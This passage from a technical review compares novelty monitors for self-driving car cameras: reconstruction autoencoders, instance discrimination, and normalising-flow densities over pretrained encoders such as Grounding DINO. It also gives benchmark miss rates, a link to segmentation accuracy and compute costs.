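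| Condition | Novel images | Reconstruction error | Instance discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 396 | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| Dusk or dawn | 778 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Night | 3,929 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| All three | 5,103 | 0.750 | 0.783 |

Instance discrimination performed better in every condition, but the margin was large only for rain. The difference in the last row is small because night images make up 77% of the novel set. Wrong and ambiguous labels in the dataset reduced the performance of both methods. For example, one image labelled as clear looks rainy.

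Night usually raised the reconstruction error on these real drives, which adds to the evidence on darkness. But the comparison used only one autoencoder design, and Mosin and Staron's tests on CARLA showed how much such designs can differ.

### Densities over pretrained features

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used features from networks that other organisations had already trained. They tested several versions of CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and text; DINO and DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions. The monitor uses only the image encoder, which turns each frame into a feature vector. A density model fitted to the nominal frames then measures how probable that vector is.

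The simplest scores measure a frame's average similarity to the training images or its similarity to their mean. More flexible models can describe several separate clusters of nominal scenes. The best results came from a normalising flow, a reversible network of the same family as Glow. If g is the network's mapping from features to noise, the density of a feature vector f is

p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J|

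where N is the density of the standard Gaussian and J, the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches the space. If a single nominal feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, g(f) = (f − 5) / 0.5 and |det J| = 2. A value of 5 then has a density of 0.80, and a value of 7 has 0.0003.

This flow, which models features, scored dense fog as novel, whereas Glow, which modelled pixels, wrongly scored plain images as familiar. The choice of input evidently matters as much as the kind of density model.

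Keser and colleagues used Cityscapes as nominal data for most tests. Their baselines included seven scores computed from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, such as softmax entropy and GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients. They also fitted densities to features from networks trained on ImageNet and from autoencoders trained on Cityscapes. None of these baselines uses reconstruction error, because the autoencoder scores use only the encoders. The benchmark shows that pretrained features beat an autoencoder's latent code but does not compare them with reconstruction error.

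The next table gives the share of novel frames missed when 5% of nominal frames raise a false alarm.

| Score | Lost and Found | Objects added to Cityscapes | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Same type of encoder, trained on ImageNet, with flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Softmax entropy | 88% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
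| Autoencoder code of 1,024 numbers, with flow | 65% | Not reported | Not reported | 81% |

GradNorm nearly matched Grounding DINO in fog and rain without an outside model, although it needs access to the segmentation network. Pretraining made the largest difference for new objects.

The result for Lost and Found is surprisingly good for a whole-frame score, since the obstacles are so small. Cityscapes and Lost and Found come from different recordings, so the monitor may have detected the unfamiliar streets instead of the obstacles. Scoring Lost and Found frames without obstacles would test this. The objects added to Cityscapes avoid that problem, but the image generator may have left traces that a monitor can detect.

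ACDC, a set of real drives in bad conditions, tests weather more fairly because it pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one from the same place. With clear images as nominal data, Grounding DINO and the flow missed 8% of foggy images, 2% of night images, 4% of snowy ones and 35% of rainy ones. The rainy images mostly show wet roads after rain, whereas the artificial rain puts drops on the lens.

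When both content and conditions changed, the same monitor flagged every obstacle image from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and every street scene from the Indian Driving Dataset. These datasets differ from Cityscapes in many ways, so perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds.

The best combination was also hard to predict. On the added objects, Grounding DINO missed 2% with a flow, 58% with a mixture of Gaussians and 82% with similarity to the mean. In light artificial fog, it missed 36% with a flow, while the two best DINOv2 versions missed 83% and 88%.

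### The link to segmentation errors

Keser and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar frames cause more segmentation errors. They ranked images from the Indian Driving Dataset by likelihood under the Cityscapes model and kept only the most familiar. The table shows the IoU of three Cityscapes segmentation networks, averaged over all classes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
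|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Top 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Top 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Top 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

All three networks improved at every step, which is good evidence that the score carries some information about errors. However, the gain was only four to six percentage points after discarding three quarters of the images. The experiment also did not compare this ranking with one based on softmax entropy or reconstruction error.

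A working alarm would not make these selections, so at a threshold that flags 5% of Cityscapes images, it would flag nearly every Indian image, including those that the networks segment well. Ranjbar and colleagues had likewise found that segmentation loss tended to rise with novelty, but with considerable scatter.

### The case for keeping reconstruction

One argument for reconstruction is that a fleet can train the monitor on its own unlabelled recordings. A fleet can also train an instance-discrimination monitor this way, and that method outperformed reconstruction on Berkeley DeepDrive. Developers who use a pretrained encoder also fit the density model to their own nominal frames.

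A stronger argument for the autoencoder is that it doesn't depend on an outside model. The maker of a pretrained encoder chooses its training data, which may include the conditions the monitor should flag. DINOv2's training data, for example, included Cityscapes and ACDC. But in Keser's benchmark, the autoencoder features did much worse than the pretrained ones. A fleet has far more recordings than Cityscapes contains, so an encoder trained on them might narrow the gap.

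An autoencoder can also need much less computation. Grounding DINO's better encoder processed about 16 full-size images a second on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card. Six cameras at ten frames a second would need nearly four such cards, unless the monitor shrank the images or skipped frames. CLIP's fastest encoder processed 64 images a second but was less accurate.

Reconstruction gives an error map that an engineer can inspect after an alarm, while Keser's monitor gives only one number per frame. The map helps only if it marks the cause of the alarm, and plain autoencoders also mark tree edges and other fine detail. Keser and colleagues argue that pixel-level detectors produce too many false positives to replace a whole-frame alarm and that the two should work together. Ranjbar and colleagues extended their features to image segments, so a feature-based monitor can also show where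 the novelty is.

Reconstruction is easiest to justify for inputs that pretrained image encoders do not cover. An autoencoder can learn from optical flow, lidar sweeps or messages between software modules without a large outside dataset. Results on these inputs are mixed. Flow reconstruction outperformed prediction in the weight comparison on AnoVox, but the autoencoder that monitored Apollo's messages was little better than chance on the highway. For lidar, Jiang and colleagues' strong results also depended on a pretrained network.
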